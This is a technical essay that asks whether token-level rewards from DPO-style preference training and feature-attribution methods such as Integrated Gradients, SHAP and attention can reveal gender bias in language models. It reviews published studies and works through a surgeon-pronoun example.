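Here $R$ is the reward model's score and $y^{\le t}$ is the response up to and including token $t$. In one example, someone asks whether Walt Disney was the original creator of Mickey Mouse. The response begins with "Yes", then repeats the claim in a full sentence, and receives a total score of 0.8. Under RED, "Yes" gets the largest share of that score because the reward model's estimate rises most there. The words that name Disney and Mickey Mouse receive little of it because they come later.

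Jiahui Li and colleagues show that dividing the score in this way leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and they add that even a suboptimal division can train a model well. So here too, successful training is poor evidence for any particular division. Some divisions do work worse in practice, however. When the researchers divided the score according to the reward model's attention instead, their question-answering models did worse than with the undivided score.

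### The case for DPO's own division

An auditor could reply that nobody has to choose among these divisions, because DPO already provides one, the implicit token reward. For a fixed trained model and reference model, each token has exactly one such value. *T-REG* (2024) describes DPO as redistributing a response's reward to its tokens.

This choice isn't arbitrary either. Rafailov and colleagues show that for an optimally trained model

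$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}=r(s_t,a_t)+V^*(s_{t+1})-V^*(s_t)$$

where $V^*(s)$, the value of a text, measures how much reward the model can expect from that point on. The right-hand side is itself a shaped reward with $V^*$ as the potential, and it comes out the same whichever equivalent division we start from. It is called the advantage of a token, since it measures how much better the token is than what the model could expect just before writing it. In the example above, where annotators did not care about the pronoun, both "he" and "she" would get zero after "brilliant". The misleading 1.0 from division B would disappear.

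Some evidence suggests that implicit token rewards can mark the right words. Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. They then planted two errors in a correct summary of a post about a job offer, changing the salary from 38k to 250k and the entry-level position to a management position. The implicit token rewards picked out both errors and hardly changed for the other words. They also picked out the planted errors in two more examples, "busted knee" and "iPhone". The training labels recorded only which whole summary was better, so the model must have learned from many comparisons that details which contradict the post are bad.

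This is a good result for the auditor, and planting an error to see whether the scores find it is the right kind of test. But the examples are few, and the researchers call them qualitative and ask for larger studies. A contradicted fact is also easier to detect than a stereotype. "250k" is wrong because it contradicts the post, regardless of who reads it. The word "he" is correct in a sentence about a male surgeon, so the bias shows only in how the annotators choose across many such sentences.

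Varied pairs can also separate the effect of the pronoun from that of the adjective. Suppose that both sentences say "brilliant" and only the pronoun differs. If annotators choose "he" half the time, they don't care about the pronoun. If they choose it 69% of the time, the male version is worth 0.8 more. Adding pairs in which only the adjective differs shows how much of the original gap of 1.0 came from each word. Shaping does not affect these differences, because it never changes the gap between two complete responses to the same prompt.

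The evidence of bias in this case comes from comparing complete sentences, though, and the auditor would not need token scores to find it. Real preference pairs are also rarely so tidy. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pair-wise Data for Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that the two responses are usually written separately and often differ in superficial ways. They sorted 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, into six groups by edit distance, which measures how much one would have to change to turn one response into the other. In the group with the most similar pairs it was 0.57, and in the group with the least similar ones it was 0.95. (The scale seems to run to 1, for responses with nothing in common.)

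Jiang and colleagues therefore had a language model rewrite each rejected response, changing only the undesirable parts and using the chosen response as a guide. This lowered the distance in the most similar group to 0.45 and improved training. An auditor should be careful with such pairs, however, because the edits reflect the model's guess about which words the annotator disliked. If the model leaves the pronoun unchanged, the pronoun is the same in both versions and drops out of the comparison.

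### Credit goes to the word that settles the outcome

Even if DPO training works perfectly, the implicit token reward can credit the wrong word. The advantage formula assigns credit where the expected reward changes. If an early word makes a stereotyped ending nearly certain, most of the change happens at that word, so the ending gets little credit.

Suppose annotators care only about the pronoun and reward a male surgeon with 1 and a female one with 0. Before training, the reference model writes "brilliant" or "gentle" with equal probability. It follows "brilliant" with "he" 95% of the time and "gentle" with "he" 30% of the time. With β = 1, the value of an unfinished text is the log of the average of $e^{\text{reward}}$ over the endings that the reference model would write. Before the adjective the value is 0.73. It rises to 0.97 after "brilliant" and falls to 0.42 after "gentle". The optimally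 trained model then has these implicit token rewards:

| Token | What annotators reward | Implicit token reward |
|---|---|---|
| "brilliant" | 0 | 0.24 |
| "he", after "brilliant" | 1 | 0.03 |
| "she", after "brilliant" | 0 | −0.97 |
| "gentle" | 0 | −0.31 |
| "he", after "gentle" | 1 | 0.58 |
| "she", after "gentle" | 0 | −0.42 |

In the chosen sentence, "brilliant" scores about seven times as high as "he", although no annotator cared about the adjective. From these scores, an auditor would probably conclude that people like skilled surgeons. A smaller β would change the size of the scores but not the pattern.

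"He" cannot score high here because training can raise its probability from 95% to at most 100%, which limits its log ratio to about 0.05. The higher the probability the reference model already gives a stereotyped word, the lower this limit is. This is a problem for bias detection because most large language models have learned many stereotypes before they are trained on preferences.

The rejected sentence is more revealing because "she" has the most extreme score in it, although the score for "gentle" is close. By far the clearest sign of gender bias is the −0.97 for "she" after "brilliant", but neither sentence in the pair contains that combination. To find it, the auditor would have to run a counterfactual test by swapping the pronoun and scoring the new sentence. Running this test requires the auditor to suspect gender bias already.

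Jiang and colleagues measured the probability the model gave, during DPO training, to each token in the stretches of rejected responses that their rewriting had changed. The first token of a wrong stretch usually had a low probability, while the following ones had much higher probabilities because they fit what came before. They measured probabilities, not log ratios, but their results suggest that a score based on low probability would mark the start of an objectionable phrase and not necessarily its offensive part.

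Researchers who use the log ratio to select tokens tend to skip over this problem. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) present a method called SePO in *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation*. They train a small oracle model with DPO and use it to compute each token's log ratio. They then train a larger model only on the 30% of tokens with the highest ratios in each chosen response and the 30% with the lowest in each rejected one.

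Their derivation starts from the advantage formula, which includes value terms. When they sum over a whole response, all the value terms cancel except the first, which both responses share, so they drop the value terms and call the remaining log ratio the token's reward. Dropping them is correct for the total but not for a single token. In the surgeon example, the value terms move the credit from "he" to "brilliant".

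SePO nevertheless trains models well. A 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained with it won 17.5% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 after a correction for length, against 13.7% with DPO. SePO's loss function also differs from DPO's in other ways, so token selection may not explain the whole gain. It may be sensible to train on "brilliant" if that word leads to the preferred ending, but selecting it for that reason does not show an auditor what annotators liked.

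### Do real scores pick out the important words?

The surgeon example assumed perfect training, but real training adds errors. *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows the implicit token rewards for two answers to a school mathematics problem. Line breaks scored high in both the correct and the incorrect answer, while amounts such as "$7" and "$133", on which the solution depended, did not stand out. Jiang and colleagues give another example, in which the task was to sort five numbers in descending order. Their DPO model gave a few wrong tokens, including the number "13", a lower reward, but otherwise the rewards were "nearly uniform". Both teams were promoting rival methods and may have chosen examples that suited them, as Rafailov and colleagues may have.

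Chen and colleagues also compared the DPO log ratio with their own token-level reward model, Q-RM. The log ratio, summed over the whole response, was better at telling correct from incorrect solutions. But a language model trained on the log ratio's individual token scores solved 68.7% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 72.2% for one trained on Q-RM's scores. So a model can be better at predicting the label and still divide the credit among tokens less usefully. Accuracy on held-out preference pairs, which developers routinely report, is therefore weak evidence of whether the token scores are right.

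### How the scores change during training

The most detailed measurements come from *Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, 2026), which tested whether the same tokens remain important throughout training. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs with ordinary DPO and saved it at 15 evenly spaced points. At each point, they calculated the implicit token rewards for the same 200 samples and ranked the tokens by the size of the reward, ignoring its sign.

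Only 56% of the tokens ranked in the top fifth early in training were also there late in training. The correlation with the final ranking grew gradually during training.

Zhao and colleagues then built a method that updates the weights continually. Their argument starts from the assumption that each token has a true reward $r_t^*$, and that the implicit reward equals this true reward plus noise with variance $\sigma_t^2$. The weights that keep the noise in the total as low as possible are then

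$$c_t\propto\frac{|r_t^*|}{\sigma_t^2}$$

If two tokens have the same true reward but one is four times as noisy, the noisier one should get a quarter of the weight. The true reward and the noise are unknown, so Se-DPO uses the size of the implicit reward in place of the true reward, and the reference model's entropy (how uncertain it is about the next token) in place of the noise. During training, a tiny neural network learns how to combine these two substitutes into a weight, called the token's credit. For roughly the first 4% of steps, every token gets a weight of 1.

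In a separate run with this method, the credits shifted even more than the raw rewards. Only 33.6% of the tokens that started in the top fifth were still there at the end, compared with 56% for the raw rewards. In a 100-token response, that would be about 7 of the top 20 for the credits and about 11 for the raw rewards. Two random selections of 20 would share 4 on average, so the early credit ranking predicted the final one only slightly better than chance.

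These changes matter for training. Zhao and colleagues also tested a version that calculates the credits once, at the end of the initial phase, and then freezes them. With a Llama model of 8 billion parameters, it won 41.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, barely more than DPO's 40.8%, while the continually updated credits reached 50.6%. (On another test, MT-Bench, the score fell from 8.2 with DPO to 6.9.)

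One measure of noise in the scores is how much each token's implicit reward varied over the second half of training. This variation had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the reference model's entropy, so scores tended to fluctuate most where the reference model spread its probability over many possible next tokens. This strong correlation mostly reflects tokens with small rewards. It was weaker among tokens with large rewards, which an auditor would look at first, so entropy is less helpful for deciding which of those scores to trust. Some of the variation may also be learning rather than noise, since a token's reward should change while the model is still learning a preference.

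The auditor gets a fairly stable score where the reference model is nearly certain to write "he", but the ceiling described above prevents that score from getting high. Where the model is unsure about the next word, the score can go higher but is less reliable.

Zhao and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues' observation about line breaks and argue that such noisy scores arise early in training and are not an inherent limitation. The hypothesis is reasonable, but their own data do not establish it.

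The correlation with the final ranking has to reach 1 at the end, because the final ranking is then compared with itself. The rankings would also settle if the learning rate fell towards zero, as it did in Zhao and colleagues' main experiments. A second run with a different random seed would have been a better test, since it could show whether the same tokens become important each time. Too little training is unlikely to explain the line breaks in Chen and colleagues' results, because they trained their reward models on 45,364 pairs of mathematics solutions, more than twenty times as many pairs as in Zhao and colleagues' tracking experiment.

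A high score for a line break isn't always a mistake. Zhao and colleagues found that line breaks could get high credit in poetry, where they are part of the form.

Zhao and colleagues state that the implicit token reward is not unique under potential-based shaping, and that Se-DPO "does not claim invariance to all such decompositions". They use the log ratio as a convention because it is "reproducible for a fixed policy–reference pair" and works in practice. That is enough for a training method, but a convention can't support an auditor's report that "he" caused a preference, because that is a claim about the annotators.

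### Which checkpoint should an auditor read?

If the important tokens change during training, an auditor must choose which checkpoint (saved version of the model) to use. Yang and colleagues do not address this in their claim about TI-DPO, although their method recalculates its weights for every batch.

Scores from the first checkpoint can't reveal bias learned from preference labels, because no label has affected the model yet. To find out which words training pushed hardest in a particular pair, an auditor needs the weights from the step in which the model saw that pair, and developers would have to save them at the time. To find out what the finished model has learned, an auditor would naturally use the final checkpoint. But its scores reflect the whole dataset, so a high score for "he" in one pair may come from thousands of other pairs and have nothing to do with why the annotator labelled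 this pair that way.

At late checkpoints, even words in chosen responses can also have negative implicit rewards. Rafailov and colleagues show that the average reward over text that the reference model would write must fall below zero as the model moves away from the reference model. Developers often train the reference model on the chosen responses first, and then the chosen responses themselves tend to become less likely during DPO, though the likelihood of the rejected ones falls further. So "he" could have a negative score even though annotators prefer it, and an auditor should compare its score with those of the alternatives rather than with zero.

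The scores also depend on the model that produces them. Kailai Yang and colleagues trained SePO oracles of different sizes on the same preference data. The larger oracles gave some tokens extreme scores, while the small ones gave most tokens similar scores and had trouble separating the key tokens from the rest. When the researchers used the oracles to select tokens for a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the 1.4-billion-parameter oracle led to a win rate 9.15 points higher than the 70-million-parameter one. An auditor using a small model could therefore miss tokens that a larger one would flag, even with the same labels.

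A careful auditor would therefore calculate the scores at several late checkpoints, repeat the training with different random seeds, and keep only the tokens that score high every time. This would remove a lot of noise, but it wouldn't correct a systematic error. The bell curve in TI-DPO's weights gives more weight to tokens in the middle of the sentence at every checkpoint and with every seed. In the surgeon example, "brilliant" would score higher than "he" in every well-trained model.

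## Do attribution scores show what a model relies on?

An auditor could ask which words the trained model relies on instead of trying to explain the annotators' choices, because a learned preference for male surgeons is a problem whatever the annotators had in mind. Researchers designed attribution scores to answer this question and have tested them for years outside preference training. With the right method for the model, the scores can confirm a dependence that the auditor already suspects, but they are much worse at revealing one that nobody suspects. Several methods also favour certain positions or words regardless of what the model has learned, or work better for one gender than the other.

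### Measuring faithfulness

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the model's output depends on, whether or not it looks sensible. For example, if a model rates surgeons by the number of commas in their introductions, a faithful explanation highlights the commas.

Suppose a classifier trained on preference labels gives the surgeon sentence with "he" an 80% chance of being the preferred answer, and an attribution method ranks "he" as the most important word. Researchers commonly check such a ranking by deleting the top tokens, or by deleting everything else:

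$$\text{comprehensiveness}=p(x)-p(x\setminus r)\qquad\qquad\text{sufficiency}=p(x)-p(r)$$

Here $p$ is the model's probability for its answer, $x$ is the full text, $r$ contains only the top-ranked tokens, and $x\setminus r$ is the text without them. If deleting "he" lowers the probability from 80% to 60%, comprehensiveness is 0.20. If the model still gives 70% when it sees only "he", sufficiency is 0.10. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency, because low sufficiency means the probability drops little when the model sees only the top-ranked tokens.

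Both measures can mislead. "He" on its own is not a sentence, and a model that has only seen sentences may react to the broken text rather than to the missing information. Deletion also fails when the text is redundant. If the introduction also mentioned "his patients", deleting "he" might change very little, even in a model that relies heavily on gender.

Some researchers therefore use soft versions, which leave every token in place but blank out part of its embedding, depending on its score. According to *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), these can also compare methods unfairly, because when one method's scores are higher on average than another's, the test retains a different amount of information for each. The paper proposes retaining the same amount for every method.

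*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) draws a definition with two conditions from these difficulties. The scores must predict how the model's output changes when the input changes, and the changed input must be of a kind the model saw in training. Gradient methods fail the first condition because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change in a token's embedding, whereas replacing "he" with "she" is a large change. Methods that delete or mask words usually fail the second condition.

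Researchers can also insert a marker word into training texts so that it determines the label, confirm that the model has learned this rule, and check whether the attribution method ranks the marker first. This is the most convincing of the tests, but the inserted dependence is unusually consistent. A method that detects a word that always determines the label may still miss one that tips the choice in six cases out of ten.

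### The attention debate

In the 2010s, many researchers treated a model's attention weights as an explanation of its output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, challenged this with experiments on recurrent networks, an older type of language model. They ranked words by attention and compared that ranking with two others, one by gradient and one by how much the output changed when they left out the word. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the average agreement for a task ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for gradients and from 0.05 to 0.44 for leaving words out.

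Jain and Wallace also searched for different attention weights that would produce the same prediction. In one negative film review, the model's attention fell mostly on "waste". They constructed weights that fell on "was" instead, and the output stayed at 0.01, a confident negative. They argued that the two words could not both be responsible for the prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but not the second experiment. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each text while leaving the rest of the network unchanged, so no trained model had produced the alternative weights. Some of the tasks also hardly needed attention, so changing it would have little effect. A classifier of news articles scored 0.960 on F1, a common measure of accuracy, with equal weights for all words and 0.964 with learned attention.

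Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained complete models to make similar predictions with different attention, and passed the weights on to a simpler model that looks at each word in isolation. On film reviews, this simpler model scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones. The original attention evidently contained real information about which words mattered. (In a fourth task, classifying types of anaemia, the alternative weights did just as well.)

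The debate has since become somewhat less important. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) proposed that anyone who wants faithful importance scores for input words should use methods built for that purpose, and the survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) considered the dispute unlikely to end soon. The debate still matters for training methods such as AttentionPO, which use attention to weight tokens.

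### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Two of the most popular purpose-built methods, Integrated Gradients and SHAP, can also be unreliable. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's gradients on the way from a baseline, such as an all-zero input, to the actual input. SHAP averages the effect of adding a feature to different combinations of the others. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that both can be no better than guessing at predicting how a model would respond to a changed input.

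The proof uses two properties that people usually consider strengths of these methods. The methods are complete, meaning that the feature scores for an input add up to the difference between the model's output for that input and its output for the baseline. They are also linear, meaning that if a model's output is the sum of separate effects of its features, each feature's score depends only on its own effect.

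A score that satisfies completeness may not show how a model responds to small changes in a feature. Suppose a bank's model predicts loan approval from income alone, and the baseline is an income of zero. Completeness then requires the score for income to equal the prediction at the applicant's income minus the prediction at zero. If that difference is 0.3, the score is 0.3 whether the approval curve is rising, flat or falling around the applicant's income, so the applicant can't tell from the score whether earning a little more would help.

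Bilodeau and colleagues generalize this to many features. For any behaviour near the input and any attribution score, they construct a model that has both. An auditor who sees only the scores therefore faces the limit

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

where both quantities refer to the worst case. A test that flags every model which depends on a feature with at least 80% probability must also flag some model that does not depend on it with at least 80% probability. Flipping a weighted coin does equally well.

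The theorem assumes that the feature can vary over a range around the input, that the baseline lies partly outside that range, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to include functions made of straight pieces, as ordinary neural networks are. It also assumes that the auditor knows nothing else about the model. In linear models, for example, the scores are correct. Because the theorem is a worst-case result, it does not show that the scores are useless for the models that training actually produces.

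Experiments suggest that attribution scores often fail to show what a model relies on. Researchers trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then tested whether attribution methods could tell if an output was sensitive to a feature and in which direction. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients and two other local methods, SmoothGrad and LIME, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images.

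Plain gradients are not complete, so the theorem does not apply to them or to the gradient scores in TI-DPO. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that a gradient correctly identifies sensitivity to sufficiently small changes. This result helps little in an audit of gender bias, because replacing "he" with "she" is too large a change for it to cover.

The theorem does not rule out the simple alternative of changing the input many times and observing the output. In one example, the researchers calculate that about 20,000 model evaluations would detect a dependence on any of ten features over 90% of the time, without false alarms. A pronoun has far fewer relevant alternatives than a continuous feature has values, so a counterfactual test on one sentence may need only two evaluations. But the auditor has to decide in advance what to change.

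Features in preference data are often correlated. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a newer, computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete (meaning that it ranks all the features). For example, if good introductions of surgeons usually contain both "brilliant" and "he", two models can predict the labels equally well while one relies on the adjective and the other on the pronoun. A ranking that is faithful to each model must then change from one to the other. An auditor who retrains a model and gets a new ranking may therefore have two faithful explanations of two different models.

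### Confirming a suspicion or finding a surprise

Attribution scores have done best in tests that use planted words. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, added artificial examples to three datasets of film reviews and online comments. In the simplest version, one special token determined the label. In the others, the label depended on a token that counted only when a second token was present, or on the order of two tokens. Models trained on the altered data followed the planted rules in at least 99.7% of test cases, while models trained on the original data performed at chance on the same cases, so the researchers knew which tokens the scores should identify.

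The table below gives the share of planted tokens at the top of the ranking, as a range over the nine combinations of dataset and rule. BERT is a transformer, like today's large language models, and the LSTM is a recurrent network. For Integrated Gradients and LIME, the figures come from one of the better settings on each model.

| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient (L1 or L2 norm) | 0.87–1.00 | 0.29–1.00 |
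| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.47–0.99 | 0.71–1.00 |
| LIME (masks random words and fits a simple model) | 0.59–1.00 | 0.66–1.00 |

Gradient size, which other researchers had dismissed as too crude, was nearly perfect on BERT. TI-DPO also summarizes its gradients by their size, so this result is probably the best outside evidence for it. But TI-DPO takes the gradient of a next-token prediction that has little to do with the preference, whereas Bastings and colleagues took the gradient of the classifier's output for the label.

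Success also depended heavily on the model, how the score was calculated, and the planted rule. The same gradient score found only about half the planted tokens in most LSTM tests. Averaging the numbers in the gradient, instead of adding up their sizes, reduced BERT's score to between 0.34 and 0.46. On the LSTM, gradient times input found all the rules that used one token, but only 35% of the tokens in long reviews when a second token had to be present. An auditor can't know which of these cases a new model with an unknown bias resembles.

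Bastings and colleagues always knew which tokens they were looking for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when the user doesn't know what to look for. They used images, mainly X-rays, and trained some models to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. When they showed a model trained to rely on the tag an image that contained it, the heatmaps highlighted the tag. The blur was harder to detect, even when the researchers knew about it.

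The heatmaps also highlighted the tag in models that did not use it. On X-rays of hands, a gradient heatmap's similarity to an ideal heatmap that highlights only the tag was 0.65 for models that relied on the tag and 0.56 for models that did not. Similarly, an auditor may see "he" highlighted even though the model barely uses the word.

In a second experiment, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a classifier of dog breeds. Participants who didn't know about the possible shortcuts did not reliably reject a faulty model, whichever explanation they saw. With heatmaps, the median rating of the faulty model was 3, whether or not people knew about the shortcuts. The only group that clearly rejected it, with a median of 2, knew about the shortcuts and saw scores for named concepts, such as "stripes", instead of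 heatmaps.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that heatmaps may contain information about a shortcut even if people cannot see it. They trained 100 models with a shortcut and 100 without, then trained a classifier to identify which kind of model had produced a single heatmap. On new models, the classifier was right for 80% of heatmaps when the shortcut was a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise, compared with 50% for guessing. It often succeeded even on images without the shortcut.

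This is an advantage over human readers, but it doesn't solve the problem of unknown shortcuts. The classifier learned from dozens of models that had the same shortcut it was meant to detect, so whoever built the training set had to know the shortcut already. For preference data, an auditor could train models with and without a planted gender bias, then train a classifier to tell them apart by their token scores. But there is no reason to expect that classifier to detect a different bias, such as one against people with Polish surnames.

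### What the scores highlight when there is nothing to find

Another way to test an explanation is to remove what it should explain. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues popularized this test in 2018 with *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained image model's parameters with random ones, or trained a model on shuffled labels, and checked whether the heatmap changed. A heatmap that stays the same can't be showing what the model has learned, and some widely used methods failed in this way. Passing is only a minimum requirement, because a score can depend on what the model learned and still highlight the wrong words.

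In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) ran similar experiments on text. They trained models on sequences of 20 tokens with random labels. One dataset contained only full stops and commas, a second contained "table", "the" and full stops, and a third contained punctuation marks in random order. Neither a token's position nor its identity carried any information about the label, so the models performed at about chance level on new examples, as expected.

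The researchers trained BERT and its 2024 successor ModernBERT ten times each on every dataset, applied six attribution methods, and recorded which token scored highest. Without any bias, each of the 20 positions would score highest about 5% of the time. They measured the deviation from this on a scale from 0 (none) to 1. For plain gradients on BERT, the deviation was 0.39, 0.53 and 0.44 on the three datasets, compared with averages of 0.21, 0.31 and 0.30 over all six methods. With ModernBERT, plain gradients strongly favoured the first token in the sequences of full stops and commas.

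Some methods were also biased toward particular tokens. ModernBERT, the newer model, generally had less position bias than BERT but more of this lexical bias.

Part of the position bias probably comes from the model itself, since the output of a model trained on random labels may still depend on the first token because of its pretraining or its random starting weights. But if the model were the only source, all six methods should show the same preference for the same model, and they did not. Kamp and colleagues conclude that at least some of the methods add a bias of their own. The method that differed most from the others was also the one with the most position bias in all six combinations of dataset and model, so an auditor has some reason to distrust an outlier.

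The usual faithfulness measures did not reveal any of this. On the dataset where the researchers checked them, comprehensiveness and sufficiency were close to zero for all methods, because deleting tokens can't change a prediction much when it is already at chance. Plain gradients had a sufficiency of 0.00, which normally counts as a sign of a faithful explanation.

Kamp and colleagues also trained the models to recognize sentences about causes and effects, and the models did so almost perfectly. Each text contained three such sentences, and the texts covered every possible order, so the strongest clue appeared equally often at the beginning, middle and end. The biases were much smaller here. BERT's explanations leaned slightly towards the last sentence, and ModernBERT's deviations for causal texts ranged from 0.01 with LIME to 0.11 with a version of SHAP.

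These results help explain how plain gradients could be nearly perfect on BERT in the study by Bastings and colleagues but the most biased method here. A strong signal seems to outweigh a method's tendency to favour certain tokens, but when there is no signal, the scores reflect only that tendency. A stereotype that shifts annotators' choices from 50% to 60% is a signal between these two extremes. If "he" tends to appear early in sentences, a score that favours early tokens could make a weak gender bias look strong, or show one where there is none.

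### Explanations of different quality for men and women

A bias audit usually compares groups, such as the average scores for "he" and "she". This works only if the scores are equally good for both groups. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) found that the quality of the scores often differs by gender.

The researchers used three tasks: identifying the gender in a sentence, recognizing stereotypes, and predicting from short descriptions whether defendants would reoffend. For the first two, the texts came in pairs that differed only in gendered words, such as "As a woman CFO, she cut budgets ruthlessly" and the same sentence about a man. The five language models included BERT and GPT-2, and the largest had about 355 million parameters. The researchers applied six attribution methods and measured the explanations' faithfulness, robustness (how much they change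 after a slight change in the input) and complexity (how many tokens share the importance).

Of 5,040 combinations of dataset, model, method, measure and training run, 72.4% showed a statistically significant difference between explanations for male and female texts. In 54.8%, the difference also had what the researchers call a considerable effect size, at least a fifth of a standard deviation. That threshold is low, because if scores are normally distributed, a difference of that size means a random explanation from the better-served group scores better than one from the other group only about 56% of the time. Still, the share of combinations that met the threshold ranged by method from 49% for Integrated Gradients to 60% for a variant that multiplies its scores by the input.

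The differences were most common in identifying gender, where the gendered words indicate the answer. They were less common in predicting reoffending, which is closer to a realistic use, but 63% of those runs still differed significantly in comprehensiveness or sufficiency. Neither group always had better scores.

Dhaini and colleagues tested whether biased pretraining caused the difference by training BERT and GPT-2 from scratch on only the balanced sentence pairs. More than 80% of runs still showed a significant difference. They conclude that the attribution methods themselves contribute to it.

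A model trained on balanced data can still be unbalanced. For example, a classifier could learn to look for "she" and answer "male" whenever it doesn't find it. Deleting "he" would change nothing, so explanations of male sentences would score worse on comprehensiveness, however good the attribution method was. Consistent with this, the researchers found that the faithfulness differences for a given model often pointed in the same direction whichever method they used, and they take this as a sign that the model largely determines the direction.

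For an audit, the cause of an attribution error matters less than how the error affects comparisons between words. Suppose "he" and "she" each contribute 0.30 to a model's output, but the attribution method recovers 90% of the contribution for "he" and only 60% for "she". The scores are then 0.27 and 0.18, and the auditor reports a bias that doesn't exist. If the true contributions are instead 0.20 for "he" and 0.30 for "she", both words score 0.18, and the auditor misses a real difference.

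Explanations that differ between groups in complexity or robustness cause similar problems. If the importance in women's texts is spread over more words, a list of the five highest-scoring words leaves out more of it. If explanations for one group change more after a slight rewording, a word can drop off the list by chance. Dhaini and colleagues urge practitioners to check explanation quality for each group, and an auditor should do this before comparing average scores. Swapping the pronoun and comparing the model's outputs avoids these problems because it doesn't need an attribution method.

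### Attribution in large generative models

Most of these experiments used classifiers, which are small by current standards and produce one output per text. Research from 2026 introduced new methods for generative models, but it also shows that the scores are even harder to interpret for those models.

A generative model outputs each word of a response and then uses it as input for the next word. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If all the preceding words can receive credit for "noir", much of it goes to "Le chien est", which the model has just written. If only the prompt can receive credit, most of it goes to "black". Both results are correct answers to different questions.

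Nguyen applied Integrated Gradients to OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 120 factual questions. The model's own earlier words received 29% of the attribution and the question only 25%. Most of the rest went to formatting tokens, which carry no content. When Nguyen excluded the model's own words, nearly half of the five top-ranked prompt tokens changed.

The choice of which output to explain matters just as much. Rankings of prompt tokens correlated at only 0.47 to 0.62 when the scores explained a word's raw logit, its probability or its log probability, although all three seem to describe the same prediction. An auditor who wants to know why a model wrote "he" could therefore get three different lists of important words from the same method, model and sentence.

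Nguyen also found that Integrated Gradients is not complete on this model. OLMoE sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, and the selection can change abruptly along the path from the baseline to the input. With 200 steps along the path, the scores failed to account for a median of 47% of the change in output. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues therefore does not apply, but such a large error is hardly a reason to trust the scores more. The rankings did contain some information. For 91% of the predicted words, deleting tokens in the order of their scores worked better than deleting them in random order, although random order is easy to beat.

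Pramanik and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* that most existing methods suit older models and rely on linear approximations that miss how generative models work. Their method also accounts for how the gradient changes and how much information is lost when a token is masked. They report that it is consistently more faithful than existing methods and agrees better with human annotations. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) compares several methods on six language models, but with only seven prompts. More faithful scores would help an auditor, but better average results do not show that a method works equally well for texts about men and women.

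Asking a more precise question may help more than using a better method. Nguyen cites Yin and Neubig (2022), who found that scores are easier to interpret when they explain why a model wrote one word rather than a particular alternative. For the surgeon sentence, an auditor would ask which earlier words made "he" more likely than "she". If "surgeon" had the highest score, that would be evidence of a stereotype, which the auditor could check by replacing "surgeon" with "nurse".

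## How well do attribution scores find bias in practice?

Attribution scores can find biased predictions, at least when the auditor already knows which words to watch. The best evidence is a study of hate speech classifiers, where scores closely related to those in TI-DPO distinguished biased predictions from unbiased ones quite well. But preference training meets only some of the conditions that made this possible, and swapping the words directly is usually a better test when the auditor can do it.

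### How auditors usually test for bias

Most bias audits examine a model's outputs rather than how it produces them. The most common kind compares outcomes between groups. For example, a hospital might use a model to shortlist surgeons from their written references and find that it shortlists 60% of the men and 40% of the women. Comparing these rates is called demographic parity. *Challenges in Applying Explainability Methods to Improve the Fairness of NLP Models* (Balkır, Kiritchenko and colleagues, 2022) lists it alongside measures that compare how often the model is wrong about each group. These measures can disagree. If the shortlisted surgeons are exactly the qualified ones, the model makes no mistakes about either group but still fails demographic parity by 20 percentage points.

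A counterfactual test changes only the group in a text. If the model gives a reference an 80% chance with "he" and 70% with "she", the pronoun alone accounts for the 10-point difference. The test needs only one text and two runs of the model, while a group comparison needs many cases. But it can miss a lot, because people may write quite different references for men and women, and the test keeps the rest of the text the same.

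Neither kind of number shows that anyone is harmed. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that many did not explain which behaviour was harmful, to whom and why. It distinguishes allocational harms, such as unfairly denying people jobs or credit, from representational harms, such as demeaning a group or failing to recognize that it exists. Thirty of the surveyed papers gave allocational harms as a motivation, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce them.

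The word "he" is not biased in itself, although the claim about TI-DPO refers to "biased tokens". An auditor following Blodgett and colleagues would first have to state the harm, for example that the model describes female surgeons as less skilled than men with the same record, so the women may lose patients. A high weight on a pronoun could then be a clue to that harm, but would not establish it.

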